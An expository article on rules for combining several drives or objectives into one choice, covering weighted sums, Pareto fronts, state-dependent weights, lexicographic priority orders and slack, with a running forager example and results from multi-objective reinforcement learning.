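# Combining several drives into one objective: weighted sums, priority orders and nonlinear rules

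## Why an agent with several drives needs a rule for combining them

Animals eat, drink, sleep, court and hide, but they can mostly do only one of these at a time. A robot that has to recharge its battery, finish a delivery and keep out of people's way is in the same position. Whichever activity the agent chooses, it gives up what it could have gained from the others, so it needs a rule for trading one good against another. Economists, biologists and engineers have proposed many such rules, from weighted sums to strict priority orders, and these lead to very different behaviour.

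A drive is an innate source of motivation tied to one need, such as hunger, thirst or fear. Its objective is the quantity that measures success at meeting that need, such as calories eaten or the chance of living through the day. Drives set an animal's goals but leave it to choose how to reach them. The neuroscientist Rolls (2023) argues in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* that this is an efficient way for genes to work, since the animal can then choose actions to suit its circumstances. Drives are more complex than their names suggest. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that salt intake alone involves taste receptors, signals from the gut and detectors of salt concentration in the blood.

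Drives conflict because they share one body. In *The Descent of Preferences*, the philosopher Spurrett (2018) notes that an action can use up energy, water, salt and time, expose the animal to predators, and make it miss the gains from every action it passed up. Actions also bring different kinds of benefit. An animal may have to choose between drinking at a spot with few predators and eating at a riskier one where it might also find a mate. All these activities use the same muscles, and a muscle cannot contract and relax at once. The physiologist Charles Sherrington called the point where rival reflexes meet the "final common path", because only one of them can control the muscles at a time. McFarland and Sibly later built a formal argument on activities that exclude one another. Verschure, Pennartz and Pezzulo (2014), in *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice*, include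 the same constraint in their model of the rodent brain. In the model, separate systems for behaviours such as fleeing, feeding and exploring each track their own target, a higher loop shifts the priorities among them as needs and threats change, and a winner-take-all step selects a single behaviour.

An aggregation rule ranks options by their results on several objectives. Many such rules use scalarisation, which means combining each option's results into one number and comparing those numbers. The most familiar method is to multiply each result by a weight and add up the products. Strict priority ("safety first, and food only to break ties") is also an aggregation rule, although an agent can follow it without combining the results into one number.

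### Three patches

For example, a forager must pick one of three patches and stay there for the day. Each patch has a food value, the number of portions the forager will find there, and a safety score for how well it shelters the forager from predators.

| Patch | Food | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 |

Some choices need no aggregation rule at all. Suppose there were a fourth patch with food 3 and safety 3. Patch B has more of both, so a forager that wants more food and more safety can strike the fourth patch off its list without deciding how the two compare. In the standard terminology B *dominates* it. One option dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one:

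$$x \succ y \iff x_i \ge y_i \text{ for every } i, \text{ and } x_i > y_i \text{ for some } i.$$

This test cannot rank A, B and C. A has 6 more food than B but 4 less safety, and B has 4 more food than C but 6 less safety. A therefore has 10 more food than C but 10 less safety. None of the three patches dominates another, so all three lie on the Pareto front, the set of options from which the forager cannot improve on one objective without losing on another.

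*A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines the Pareto front as exactly those options that come out best under *some* rule that prefers more of each objective to less. All three patches are on the front, so each is ranked first by some sensible rule, and the choice of patch depends wholly on the choice of rule.

The front also depends on what the forager can do. If it could spend half its days at A and half at C, it would average 5 food and 5 safety, which is more of both than B offers. The example therefore assumes that the forager must choose one option and stick to it. It also doesn't specify whether a zero means a poor day or a fatal one. The forager should treat those cases differently, even though the table is the same for both.

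The remaining term is the exchange rate, which is how much of one objective an agent will give up for one more unit of another. (Economists call it the marginal rate of substitution.) It is distinct from the trade-offs the landscape offers. Moving from A to B means giving up 6 food for 4 safety, or 1.5 food per unit of safety. Moving on from B to C means giving up 4 food for 6 safety, or about 0.67 food per unit. Those ratios are fixed by the landscape, but the rate the forager will accept is its own and can change with hunger.

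### When the environment pays a list

Most of the experiments on artificial agents come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical feedback. At each step the agent takes an action in its current state, and the environment produces a new state and a numerical reward. The agent's policy determines which action it takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Its return is the total reward it collects over a run, usually with later rewards counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, three successive rewards of 1 give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

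To give such an agent several objectives, the designer lets the environment pay a list of rewards at each step, with one entry for food, one for water, and so on. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, write the value of a policy $\pi$ as

$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, \mathbf{r}_{k+1} \,\middle|\, \pi\right].$$

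Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\mathbf{r}$ is the list of rewards at a step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen. This is the ordinary formula except for the bold letters, which mark lists instead of single numbers. From a given starting point, two ordinary values are either equal or one is higher, but two lists may be like patches A and C. The agent then cannot say which policy is better until somebody supplies a scalarisation or some other aggregation rule.

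Some researchers doubt that an agent ever needs separate rewards for its drives. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that the expected total of a single numerical reward can express everything we mean by goals. Its defenders accept that agents have several objectives but, as Roijers and colleagues explain, hold that one can always choose a scalarisation (a rule for combining the objectives' values into one number) and then construct a single reward whose expected total matches the scalarised value of every policy. But the right weights may be unknown when learning has to start, and if the scalarisation is nonlinear, the converted problem may no longer have returns that add up over time, which standard learning methods require.

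Vamplew and colleagues go further and argue that animals could not rely on a single reward, because pain requires an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. That doesn't seem to follow, since an agent whose state includes its hunger and pain can weigh the two differently from moment to moment and still compute one number. Hamidi and Deacon, who also oppose the single reward, concede in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) that having many drives does not by itself rule it out.

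Their own objection is that bodily variables have lethal limits, so an animal may need to gather food while keeping its risk within a budget it can survive. If the budget applies to average risk, the only solution may be a random mixture, such as foraging half the time, whereas an agent that maximises one expected total can always do as well without randomness. It is less clear whether animals have goals of this form, since a penalty that rises steeply near the lethal limit would also keep an animal away from danger, and that penalty can be included in a single total.

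### Describing, selecting, designing

Arguments about combining drives tend to confuse three questions: which rule describes the choices an animal makes, which rule natural selection would favour, and which rule a designer should build into a machine. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in ‘common currency’ claims*, traces part of the confusion to the phrase "common currency". Scientists in several fields say that comparing options requires one, but Spurrett shows that they mean different things by it. Shizgal and Conover offered rats a choice between sugar solution and electrical stimulation of the brain. The rats responded to the value of whatever they had to forgo, and valued both rewards together at roughly the sum of their separate values. Shizgal and Conover concluded that the brain must represent all such rewards on one scale. McNamara and Houston also wrote that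 biologists need a common currency, but they meant evolutionary advantage, which scientists can use to compare options even if nothing in the animal's brain represents it.

Even a perfect description of behaviour can fail to show what mechanism produces it. Spurrett's example is the sea slug *Pleurobranchaea*, which eats nearly any animal matter it bumps into, including other slugs' eggs. It doesn't eat its own eggs while laying them, because it releases a hormone that inhibits its mouth from moving. An observer could describe the slug as placing a very low value on eating those eggs, but no part of the process compares values.

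Selection favours behaviour that raises fitness, which may not be the behaviour that best satisfies an animal's drives. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) describes a simulation that separates fitness from drives. A learning agent lives on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. It earns one point of fitness for every step on which it is not hungry, and eating prevents hunger for only one step. Drinking earns no fitness, but the agent cannot eat while thirsty, and after a drink thirst returns with a probability of one in ten at each step.

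Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to the four combinations of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. They measured how much fitness an agent gathered in a life of 75,000 steps when it learned from each reward function. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and only −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it penalised thirst even though thirst isn't part of the fitness score. Functions that only rewarded being fed did very badly. An agent with unlimited time could in principle learn the use of water from food alone, but in a limited life the built-in thirst helped. Selection on a single quantity can therefore favour an agent with two drives, and the score doesn't specify how much weight each drive should get. In nature the quantity would be something like reproductive value, which is roughly the number of offspring an animal can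 still expect to leave.

A designer has no fitness function to determine how drives should be combined, and in practice often relies on trial and error. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual routine for, say, a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. The engineer assigns a large penalty to floods, a reward to power and a smaller penalty to dry fields, trains the agent, observes its behaviour, and adjusts the numbers until that behaviour is acceptable. They call this a "semi-blind manual process" and object that it also lets the engineer make a decision that belongs to the people who live with the floods. Their best evidence that this routine can miss better solutions is a pair of studies on a machine clutch that had to engage both quickly and smoothly. The first study combined both aims into one reward and got acceptable results. The second compared several ways of combining the aims, and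 some of them did better.

An answer to one of these questions applies to the others only with further argument. The fact that rats add up the values of sugar and brain stimulation does not show that natural selection favours adding in general, let alone that a reservoir should be operated by adding up its objectives. An animal's rule helped its ancestors reproduce in the places where they lived, and a designer rarely wants that from a machine.

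### Stable and brittle rules

One test of a candidate rule is whether it can represent the trade-offs that agents really make, or that a designer really wants. If a forager reliably goes to patch B, and no setting of the rule's weights ranks B first, the rule is wrong for that forager. A good fit is weaker evidence for a rule than a bad fit is against it, because a rule with enough adjustable parts can match almost any record of choices. Sceptics make this criticism of prospect theory, a well-known model of how people choose under risk.

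The other test is whether the behaviour is stable or brittle. A rule is brittle when a small change in its weights, the units of measurement, random noise or the available options causes a large change in behaviour or the collapse of one objective. Units are the easiest of these to overlook. Counting food in grams instead of portions without adjusting the weights can change which patch ranks highest, even though the patches themselves are the same.

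The thirsty agents show that small changes in the weights can matter a great deal. While the agent was hungry, the winning reward was 0.04 lower if it was also thirsty, on a scale from −1 to 1. Singh and colleagues found that only a narrow band of penalties around that value beat the best reward that ignored thirst. Some other rewards kept the agents free of thirst for far more of their lives, but those agents gained little fitness because the reward for avoiding thirst was too high. This was one learning method in one tiny world, and the width of the band could well differ elsewhere. Engineers regularly meet a milder form of the problem. Hayes and colleagues warn that doubling the weight on power output may not double the power, because weights and outcomes are often not proportional.

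A rule can produce abrupt switches without being brittle. A forager that drops its food and runs when a hawk appears is responding to an equally abrupt change in its situation. With only three patches to choose from, any rule with adjustable weights that can favour more than one of them must have a tipping point, where a tiny change sends the forager to a different patch. A rule is worse the more the forager loses at that point, and the more easily ordinary noise or a careless choice of units pushes the forager past it.

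## Weighted sums and fixed exchange rates

A weighted sum with fixed weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ gives an option with results $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the score

$$S(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_n x_n,$$

and the agent takes the option with the highest score. The weights are positive and by convention add up to 1. This convention is harmless, because doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the ranking as it was. Only the ratios between the weights matter.

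Those ratios are exchange rates. Roijers and colleagues define a weight as the amount one unit of an objective adds to the score. If a portion of food adds 0.4 and a point of safety adds 0.6, the forager breaks even when it gives up 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 portions for one point of safety. The amounts $x_i$ don't appear in that ratio, so the rate is the same whether the forager has ten portions or only one.

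A constant exchange rate is right for some problems. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that yields several minerals, where the value of the haul is a weighted sum with the market prices per kilo as weights. A company with too much copper can sell some and buy iron at the market price, so it has no reason to care about the mixture it mines. An animal can't sell spare safety to buy water, and the portion of food that keeps it from starving presumably matters more than its tenth portion. A designer can allow for this by putting a curve with diminishing returns inside the sum, but then the exchange rate is no longer fixed.

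### Weights depend on units

Suppose the forager gives food a weight of 0.3 per portion and safety a weight of 0.7 per point. Patch A (10 food, 0 safety) scores 3, patch B (4 and 4) scores 4, and patch C (0 and 10) scores 7, so the forager goes to C. Now suppose somebody records food in grams, at 200 grams per portion, without changing the weights. Patch A, with 2,000 grams of food, now scores 600 and patch C still scores 7, so the forager goes to A.

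Multiplying one objective's scores by $k$ has the same effect as multiplying its weight by $k$, unless the weight is divided by $k$ to compensate. Here the food weight should have fallen from 0.3 per portion to 0.0015 per gram. Leaving it at 0.3 per gram gives food a weight of 60 per portion against 0.7 per point of safety, or about 0.99 to 0.01 after normalizing the weights to sum to 1. The claim that safety matters more than food because its weight is 0.7 is therefore meaningless without the units. The problem is worse for safety scores because a scale from 0 to 10 is no more natural than one from 0 to 100.

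Engineers often put all objectives on a common scale before combining them. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (Frommann, 2026), for instance, compares weighted sums with three other formulas on normalised objectives. One simple way to normalise is to divide each objective by its best available value, so that its weight represents the whole step from zero to that value.

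The weights then depend on which patches are available. With a food weight of 0.55 and a safety weight of 0.45, A scores 0.55 after normalising and C scores 0.45, so A wins. If a new patch D appears with 20 portions and no safety, the best food value becomes 20 and A's score drops to 0.275, while C's stays at 0.45. If a rival already occupies D and the forager still divides by 20, the forager will leave A for C because of a patch it cannot use. Dividing by a fixed reference amount, such as a day's energy needs, avoids this problem, but choosing that amount is another way of choosing the weight.

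### Many rewards become one

The main practical attraction of weighted sums is that they turn a problem with many objectives into an ordinary problem with one reward. Multiplying by a constant gives the same answer before or after adding, and before or after averaging, so the weights can move inside the formula for a policy's value:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \;=\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,\mathbf{r}_{k+1}\right] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{k}\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}_{k+1})\right].$$

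On the left, the agent averages its food and safety returns over its runs, then weights the averages. On the right, it combines each step's rewards into one weighted reward as they arrive, then adds these up. For example, suppose an agent receives food and safety rewards of (1, 0), then (0, 1), then (1, 1), with a discount factor of 0.9 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Its food return is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 and its safety return is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so the weighted total is 1.77. Weighting step by step gives rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 1, and their discounted total is also 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.81 = 1.77.

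With most nonlinear rules, the result depends on whether the agent adds up its rewards before applying the rule or applies the rule at each step and then adds the results. Suppose a rule counts only the smaller of two objectives, and the agent receives rewards of (3, 0) and (0, 3) in two steps. Adding first gives (3, 3), which is worth 3, but applying the rule at each step gives 0 both times, for a total of 0.

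Once the rewards are single numbers, standard algorithms apply. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes out one of them, value iteration, for a fixed set of weights:

$$v(s) \leftarrow \max_{a}\left[\sum_{i} w_i\, r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, v(s')\right].$$

For each action $a$ in a state $s$, the algorithm adds the action's weighted reward to the discounted value of the states $s'$ it may lead to, then keeps the highest total as the value of $s$. Repeating this for all states makes the values $v$ converge to a unique fixed point, which the agent can use to choose its best action in each state.

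A standard theorem about single-reward problems then applies. Roijers and colleagues point out that for any fixed weights, some best policy always takes the same action in the same state, so the agent doesn't need to randomize or remember what it has already collected. The fixed exchange rate allows this convenience, but it also means that an agent that has found no water all week will act the same way in a given state as one that has had plenty, unless the designer makes thirst part of the state.

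Keeping the objectives separate during learning still has advantages. The prices in the mine may change every day, and a miner that has worked out the best policy for each set of prices can switch at once, whereas one trained on a single combined reward must learn again. Separate values also make decisions easier to explain. Hayes and colleagues imagine a robot that smashes a vase. If it had learned from one combined reward, it could report only that swerving would have lowered its value by 3.451. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5%. Its owner could then decide whether the estimate or the weights were wrong.

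### The three patches at every weighting

Let $w$ be the weight on food and $1-w$ the weight on safety, with the patches measured in their original units. Patch A then scores $10w$, and C scores $10(1-w)$. Patch B scores $4w + 4(1-w) = 4$ whatever the weights are.

| Weight on food | A (10, 0) | B (4, 4) | C (0, 10) | Forager goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | C |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 4 | 7.5 | C |
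| 0.49 | 4.9 | 4 | 5.1 | C |
| 0.50 | 5 | 4 | 5 | A or C |
| 0.51 | 5.1 | 4 | 4.9 | A |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 4 | 2.5 | A |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 | A |

The scores of A and C always add up to 10, so the better of them scores at least 5 and always beats B. The exchange rates lead to the same result. A forager that prefers B to A must be willing to give up 1.5 portions per point of safety. Moving from B to C requires giving up only about 0.67 portions per point, so that forager always prefers C to B.

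B is on the Pareto front, and a forager could have good reasons to go there, for instance if scoring zero on either objective were fatal. No weights can express that preference. Roijers and colleagues make the same point with their mine, where one site yields only the first mineral, another only the second, and a third a little of both. If the mixed site is poor enough, no weighted sum of the two minerals can represent the preference of an owner who chooses it to keep different clients happy.

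As the weight $w$ on food crosses one half, the forager's day changes from no food and full safety to ten portions and no safety, but its best score barely changes. The score falls from 10 to 5 as $w$ rises to one half, then climbs back to 10, so its graph is a V with the corner at one half. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves that, for sequential problems, the best score as a function of the weights always consists of straight pieces and never bends downward. Each piece belongs to one policy, or to several with equal scores, and the agent switches policies at the corners.

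The jump does not lower the weighted sum, because A and C score equally at the point where it happens. It is harmful only if the true interests of the forager or its designer differ from the weighted sum, which seems likely whenever the drives are for things the agent cannot do without.

### Fronts that curve inward

Whether an option in the middle can win depends on the shape of the front. If B offered 6 food and 6 safety instead of 4 and 4, it would score 6 at every weighting and beat both rivals for any food weight between 0.4 and 0.6. B can beat both only if it lies above the straight line from A to C, whose midpoint is 5 food and 5 safety. At 4 and 4, B is below that line, so the front curves inward there and no weighting makes B win.

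On a chart with food on one axis and safety on the other, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and the weights determine its slope. The best option is the first one this line touches as it slides in from the corner where both objectives are high. Depending on the weights, that can be any point where the front bulges outward, but never one inside a dent, because the line always touches the rim first.

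Engineers knew about this problem long before reinforcement learning researchers took it up. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, already called it well known and gave a geometrical argument for it. They also explained a less obvious problem, that evenly spaced weights usually don't give evenly spaced options, even when the front bulges outward everywhere. This happens because each set of weights picks the point where the slope of the front matches the exchange rate.

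Suppose the forager can choose any amount of food $f$ from 0 to 10 portions, leaving safety of $10 - f^2/10$. If food has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, the best choice is $f = 5w/(1-w)$, up to the maximum of 10. Raising the food weight from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about 0.7 portions, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 2.5. Every weight above two thirds gives 10 portions and no safety. A designer who tries ten evenly spaced weights will see a cluster of similar policies at one end and large gaps elsewhere. Das and Dennis later developed another way of tracing the front, which gives evenly spread points and doesn't depend on the relative scales of the objectives.

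In reinforcement learning, the warning goes back at least to a 2008 paper by Vamplew and others, and a recent experiment shows how severe the problem can be. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) used the test world Deep Sea Treasure, where a submarine looks for treasure and loses one point per step, and the more valuable treasures lie farther away. The front in their version consists of ten solutions and curves inward. They trained agents under 11 weightings, spaced 0.1 apart, for 400,000 steps each, and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

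The weighted sum found two of the ten solutions, the nearest treasure and the most distant one. The other weightings led to the same two solutions or to nothing optimal. Pareto Q-learning, which tracks many policies at once and uses no weights, found nine. Shah and Jeewa also tested the Chebyshev rule, a nonlinear rule that minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, and it found three.

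The weighted sum found only the two extremes out of ten, as expected from the geometry. The geometry doesn't explain the Chebyshev result, because in theory every point on the front is optimal under some setting of that rule. Shah and Jeewa observed that agents under both rules often found solutions during training and then lost them, so the learning method probably accounts for part of the gap. Hypervolume, a common summary measure, can hide the problem. It is the area of the chart that the solutions dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. The weighted sum reached 97% of the best possible hypervolume while missing every compromise between the extremes.

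In a second world, Four-Room, the agents collected shapes of three kinds, and the weighted sum did better than the Chebyshev rule. With 64 weightings each, the weighted sum ended with 12 solutions and the Chebyshev rule with 9 according to the results table, or 14 and 11 according to the text. Nobody knows the true front of Four-Room, so we can't tell from either count how many solutions each rule missed. The shape of the front matters a great deal, and a designer often doesn't know it in advance.

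### Filling the dent with mixtures

All this assumes that the forager must stay at one patch. If it can toss a coin each morning to choose between A and C, it averages 5 food and 5 safety. B is then no longer on the front, and a rule that never sends the forager to B is right.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, show that this holds generally. They consider agents that may choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, in problems with finitely many states and actions and no fixed end. The average returns that such agents can reach form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two reachable results is also reachable. A convex set has no dents, so every policy on the front is optimal for some set of weights. Lu and colleagues conclude that researchers had been wrong to blame the weighted sum itself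 for missing parts of the front. (Roijers and colleagues had already described a simpler version, in which the agent draws one of several fixed policies by lot at the start and keeps to it.)

An agent can sometimes alternate between actions instead of choosing at random. In an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from White, an agent can choose at every step between rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking (1, 1) gives a return of 10 on each objective. Alternating between the other two actions gives about 15.8 on one objective and 14.2 on the other.

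But a mixture that is optimal for some weights is hard to obtain by setting weights. At a food weight of exactly one half, A, C and every mixture of the two score 5, so the forager has no reason to prefer an even split to any other. At 0.51 it goes to A every day. Lu and colleagues likewise find in their examples that nearly all weights lead to policies without any randomness, and the few that allow mixtures don't determine which one.

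Their remedy is to add a bonus for unpredictable choices to the reward at each step. The bonus is a strongly concave function of the action probabilities (they use entropy, which is highest when all actions are equally likely), and a number $\alpha$ sets its size. If the forager chooses only between A and C, the best probability of going to A becomes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(20w-10)/\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 2$, the forager's choice changes gradually. It goes to A on 50% of days at a food weight of 0.5, 62% at 0.55 and 73% at 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the change is nearly as abrupt as before, and the forager already goes to A on 88% of days at a food weight of 0.51. Lu and colleagues tested the idea on four simulated robot bodies and got higher returns than earlier methods based on weighted sums, with less variation between training runs than the closest of those methods. On the one body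 where they varied the bonus, a very large bonus lowered final performance. The remedy adds a nonlinear term, so it is hardly a defence of the pure weighted sum.

Mixtures help when an agent faces the same choice many times and the results are pooled. A delivery robot that is fast on some days and careful on others may satisfy an owner who looks at monthly averages. Mixtures don't help when each outcome has to be acceptable by itself. Roijers and colleagues doubt that a doctor should decide a patient's treatment by tossing a coin. Hayes and colleagues reject any dam policy that has some chance of opening the gates and emptying the reservoir, however good its other outcomes are.

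A forager makes many choices in its life, so the value of tossing a coin between A and C depends on whether it can make up for a bad day later. If it stores food and a day without shelter carries little risk, the coin toss is better than going to B. If one day without food or one day without shelter would kill it, the forager dies whichever way the coin lands and never experiences the average of 5 food and 5 safety. Whether we judge averages or single runs makes no difference to a weighted sum, but it matters a great deal for nonlinear rules.

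### Weights that change with the agent's state

Since a hungry animal doesn't value food as a well-fed one does, an obvious amendment is to let the weights depend on the agent's state $s$:

$$S(x, s) = w_1(s)\,x_1 + w_2(s)\,x_2 + \dots + w_n(s)\,x_n.$$

A forager might have a food weight of 0.8 when hungry and 0.3 when fed. It would go to A on a hungry day and to C the next day, once fed, and so alternate between them without choosing at random. The exchange rate is constant within each choice but can change between choices. The forager would still never choose B, because A or C scores higher than B whatever the weights are.

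If hunger is part of the state and the weights multiply the reward at each step, the problem still has a single reward, and the standard methods still work. But the agent no longer maximises a fixed weighting of total food and total safety, because a weight that varies from step to step cannot be factored out of the sum over steps. The agent can also plan for changes in its own weights. A fed forager will store food if it can foresee being hungry tomorrow, when the same food will earn more reward. A forager that always plans its whole future with its current weights will instead neglect to store food while fed and regret it later. The term "state-dependent weights" is ambiguous because it describes both agents.

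As a description of behaviour, the amendment is too permissive if the weights may take any value in any state. Every option that isn't in a dent or dominated is best under some set of weights, so an observer can pick weights to fit each choice after seeing it. Suppose a forager goes to A at dawn, to C at noon and to A again at dusk. Food weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 fit these choices, and other weights would fit any other sequence of A and C. Only a visit to B, or to a patch that is worse than another in every way, could count against the theory.

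The theory rules out more behaviour when the observer ties the weights to something measurable and limits how they may change. For example, the observer could require that the food weight depend only on the hours since the last meal and never fall as those hours increase. A forager that chose A over C after six hours without food must then choose A after twelve, and if it chooses C, the theory is wrong. The observer can also estimate the weights from one set of choices and use them to predict another, or derive them beforehand from what each objective contributes to survival and reproduction.

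## Strict priority orders and thresholds

Instead of setting an exchange rate, a forager can refuse to trade. It ranks its objectives, compares options on the most important one, and looks at the next only if the options are exactly tied. This rule is a lexicographic order, named after the way dictionaries sort words: the second letter matters only between words with the same first letter. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, define it for results listed in order of priority:

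$$x >_{\text{lex}} y \iff x_1 = y_1, \dots, x_{k-1} = y_{k-1} \text{ and } x_k > y_k \text{ for some } k.$$

The first entry on which two options differ decides between them, however small the difference.

A food-first forager goes to patch A, which has 10 portions of food, while the other two patches have 4 and 0. A safety-first forager goes to C. No two patches tie on either objective, so the second objective doesn't affect either choice. Neither priority order leads the forager to B, and no weighted sum could either.

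The rule appeals to designers because it needs only a ranking of the drives. Units make no difference, since 2,000, 800 and 0 grams of food are in the same order as 10, 4 and 0 portions. *LPPG-RL* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car changing lanes, which should avoid collisions first, keep to its lane second and regulate its speed third. Most people would accept that ranking at once, but few could say how many centimetres of lane drift are worth one kilometre per hour.

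### Why no score can represent strict priority

A weighted sum gives every option a score, but no scoring formula of any kind can reproduce a lexicographic order over continuous quantities. Rodriguez-Soto (2026), in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, credits the formal proof to the economist Gérard Debreu.

Suppose food and safety can each take any value from 0 to 10, food has strict priority, and a function $u$ gives the better of any two options the higher score. At any food level $f$, full safety beats no safety, so $u(f, 10) > u(f, 0)$, which leaves a gap between the two scores. At any higher food level $g$, even the least safe option beats the safest option at $f$, so $u(g, 0) > u(f, 10)$. The gap at $g$ therefore lies wholly above the gap at $f$, so no two food levels have overlapping gaps.

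Each gap contains at least one fraction, so we could label every food level with a different fraction. But we can write all the fractions in a single infinite list, which is impossible for all the numbers between 0 and 10. There are too few fractions to label every food level, so $u$ cannot exist.

The proof depends on food varying continuously. If food comes only in whole portions, the score "food + safety/11" works, because safety can add at most 10/11 and never makes up for a missing portion.

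Strict priority also conflicts with the standard theory of choice under risk. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern listed four axioms and proved that anyone who obeys them chooses as if maximising the average of a single number, called utility. One of the axioms, continuity, requires that for any three options ranked best, middle and worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as getting the middle option for certain.

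Suppose a safety-first forager has three options, with food and safety of (10, 10), (4, 10) and (0, 0), and prefers them in that order. It must choose between the middle option and a gamble that gives the first option with probability $p$ and the last otherwise. The gamble's average safety is $10p$, which is below the middle option's 10 whenever $p$ is less than 1. The forager therefore refuses the gamble even at odds of a billion to one in favour of the first option. It accepts only at $p = 1$, and no value of $p$ makes it indifferent.

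Strict priority can still be coherent. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent that obeys the other three axioms but not continuity acts as if it had a list of utilities, averaged each one, and compared the averages lexicographically. Shakerinava and colleagues extend the theorem to agents that act over many steps, and find that the best policies keep many of the convenient properties they have with a single reward. But an agent with strict priorities won't accept even a small risk to its top objective, however much it would gain on the others.

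A strict ranking of safety above food is hard to reconcile with how animals behave. An animal that leaves its shelter to feed accepts a slightly higher chance of being eaten. One could say that it still puts survival first, since starvation kills too, but it would then be weighing two causes of death against each other within one objective, not ranking safety strictly above food.

### The top objective swamps the rest

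When the top objective varies continuously, exact ties almost never happen, so the lower objectives almost never count. Suppose patch E offers 9.99 portions of food and 10 points of safety, while patch A offers 10 portions and no safety. A food-first forager still goes to A. At 200 grams per portion, it gives up 10 points of safety for two grams of food. This is absurd when food is the top objective, but Shakerinava and colleagues openly accept it because they have critical safety requirements in mind, where someone may want the smallest gain in safety to outweigh everything else.

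Noise makes the problem worse. A learning agent has to estimate how much food each patch gives, and its estimates for two equal patches might be 7.31 and 7.29 today and the other way round next week. The forager will follow the higher estimate each time and ignore safety, which should have decided between them. Rounding also changes the result. If the forager rounds to whole portions, A and E tie on food, so safety decides and it goes to E. Strict priority is unaffected by a change of units but very sensitive to measurement precision.

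Defenders of weighted sums have a reply to all this. On a finite set of options, a large enough weight on food imitates strict priority exactly. The ratio between the weights has to satisfy

$$\frac{w_{\text{food}}}{w_{\text{safety}}} > \frac{\text{safety given up}}{\text{food gained}}$$

for every pair of options that differ in food. Choosing B over C gains 4 food and gives up 6 safety, which requires a ratio above 1.5. The other two pairs require less, so any ratio above 1.5 ranks the three patches in the food-first order of A, B, C.

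Once patch E is added, choosing A over E gains 0.01 portions of food and gives up 10 of safety, so food must now weigh more than 1,000 times as much as safety. If E had 9.999 portions, the ratio would have to exceed 10,000, and no fixed ratio covers every patch the forager might meet.

So the reply holds for a known list of options, and the designer must know the smallest gap on the top objective in advance. The ratios between weights also multiply, so with three objectives and a ratio of 1,000 between neighbours, the top one weighs a million times as much as the bottom one. A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven significant digits, which leaves roughly one for the bottom objective. Qiu and colleagues complain that practitioners using this method must assign extreme weights by hand and search among the results, with no guarantee that the higher-priority objectives are met.

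On a finite set of options, any option that a strict priority order selects could also be selected by some weighted sum. Strict priority is the extreme case of a weighted sum, so it also misses the compromises that every weighted sum misses.

### Treating near-ties as ties

An obvious fix for swamping is slack, a margin within which the agent treats a difference as a tie. With a slack of one portion of food, the forager chooses the safer patch whenever two patches differ by no more than one portion. It then prefers E to A, as it should.

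Slack can send a forager round in circles. Take three patches:

| Patch | Food | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0 | 0 |
| Y | 1.4 | 5 |
| Z | 0.8 | 10 |

X and Y differ by 0.6 portions, which is within the slack, so the forager chooses by safety and prefers Y. Y and Z also differ by 0.6, so it prefers Z to Y. But Z and X differ by 1.2, which is more than the slack, so it chooses by food and prefers X to Z. These preferences form a cycle. If the forager compares its present patch with one other at a time, it will keep moving, and if each move uses a little energy, it will eventually exhaust itself. The psychologist Amos Tversky analysed this rule in 1969 and reported that some people have cyclic preferences when choosing between carefully designed gambles.

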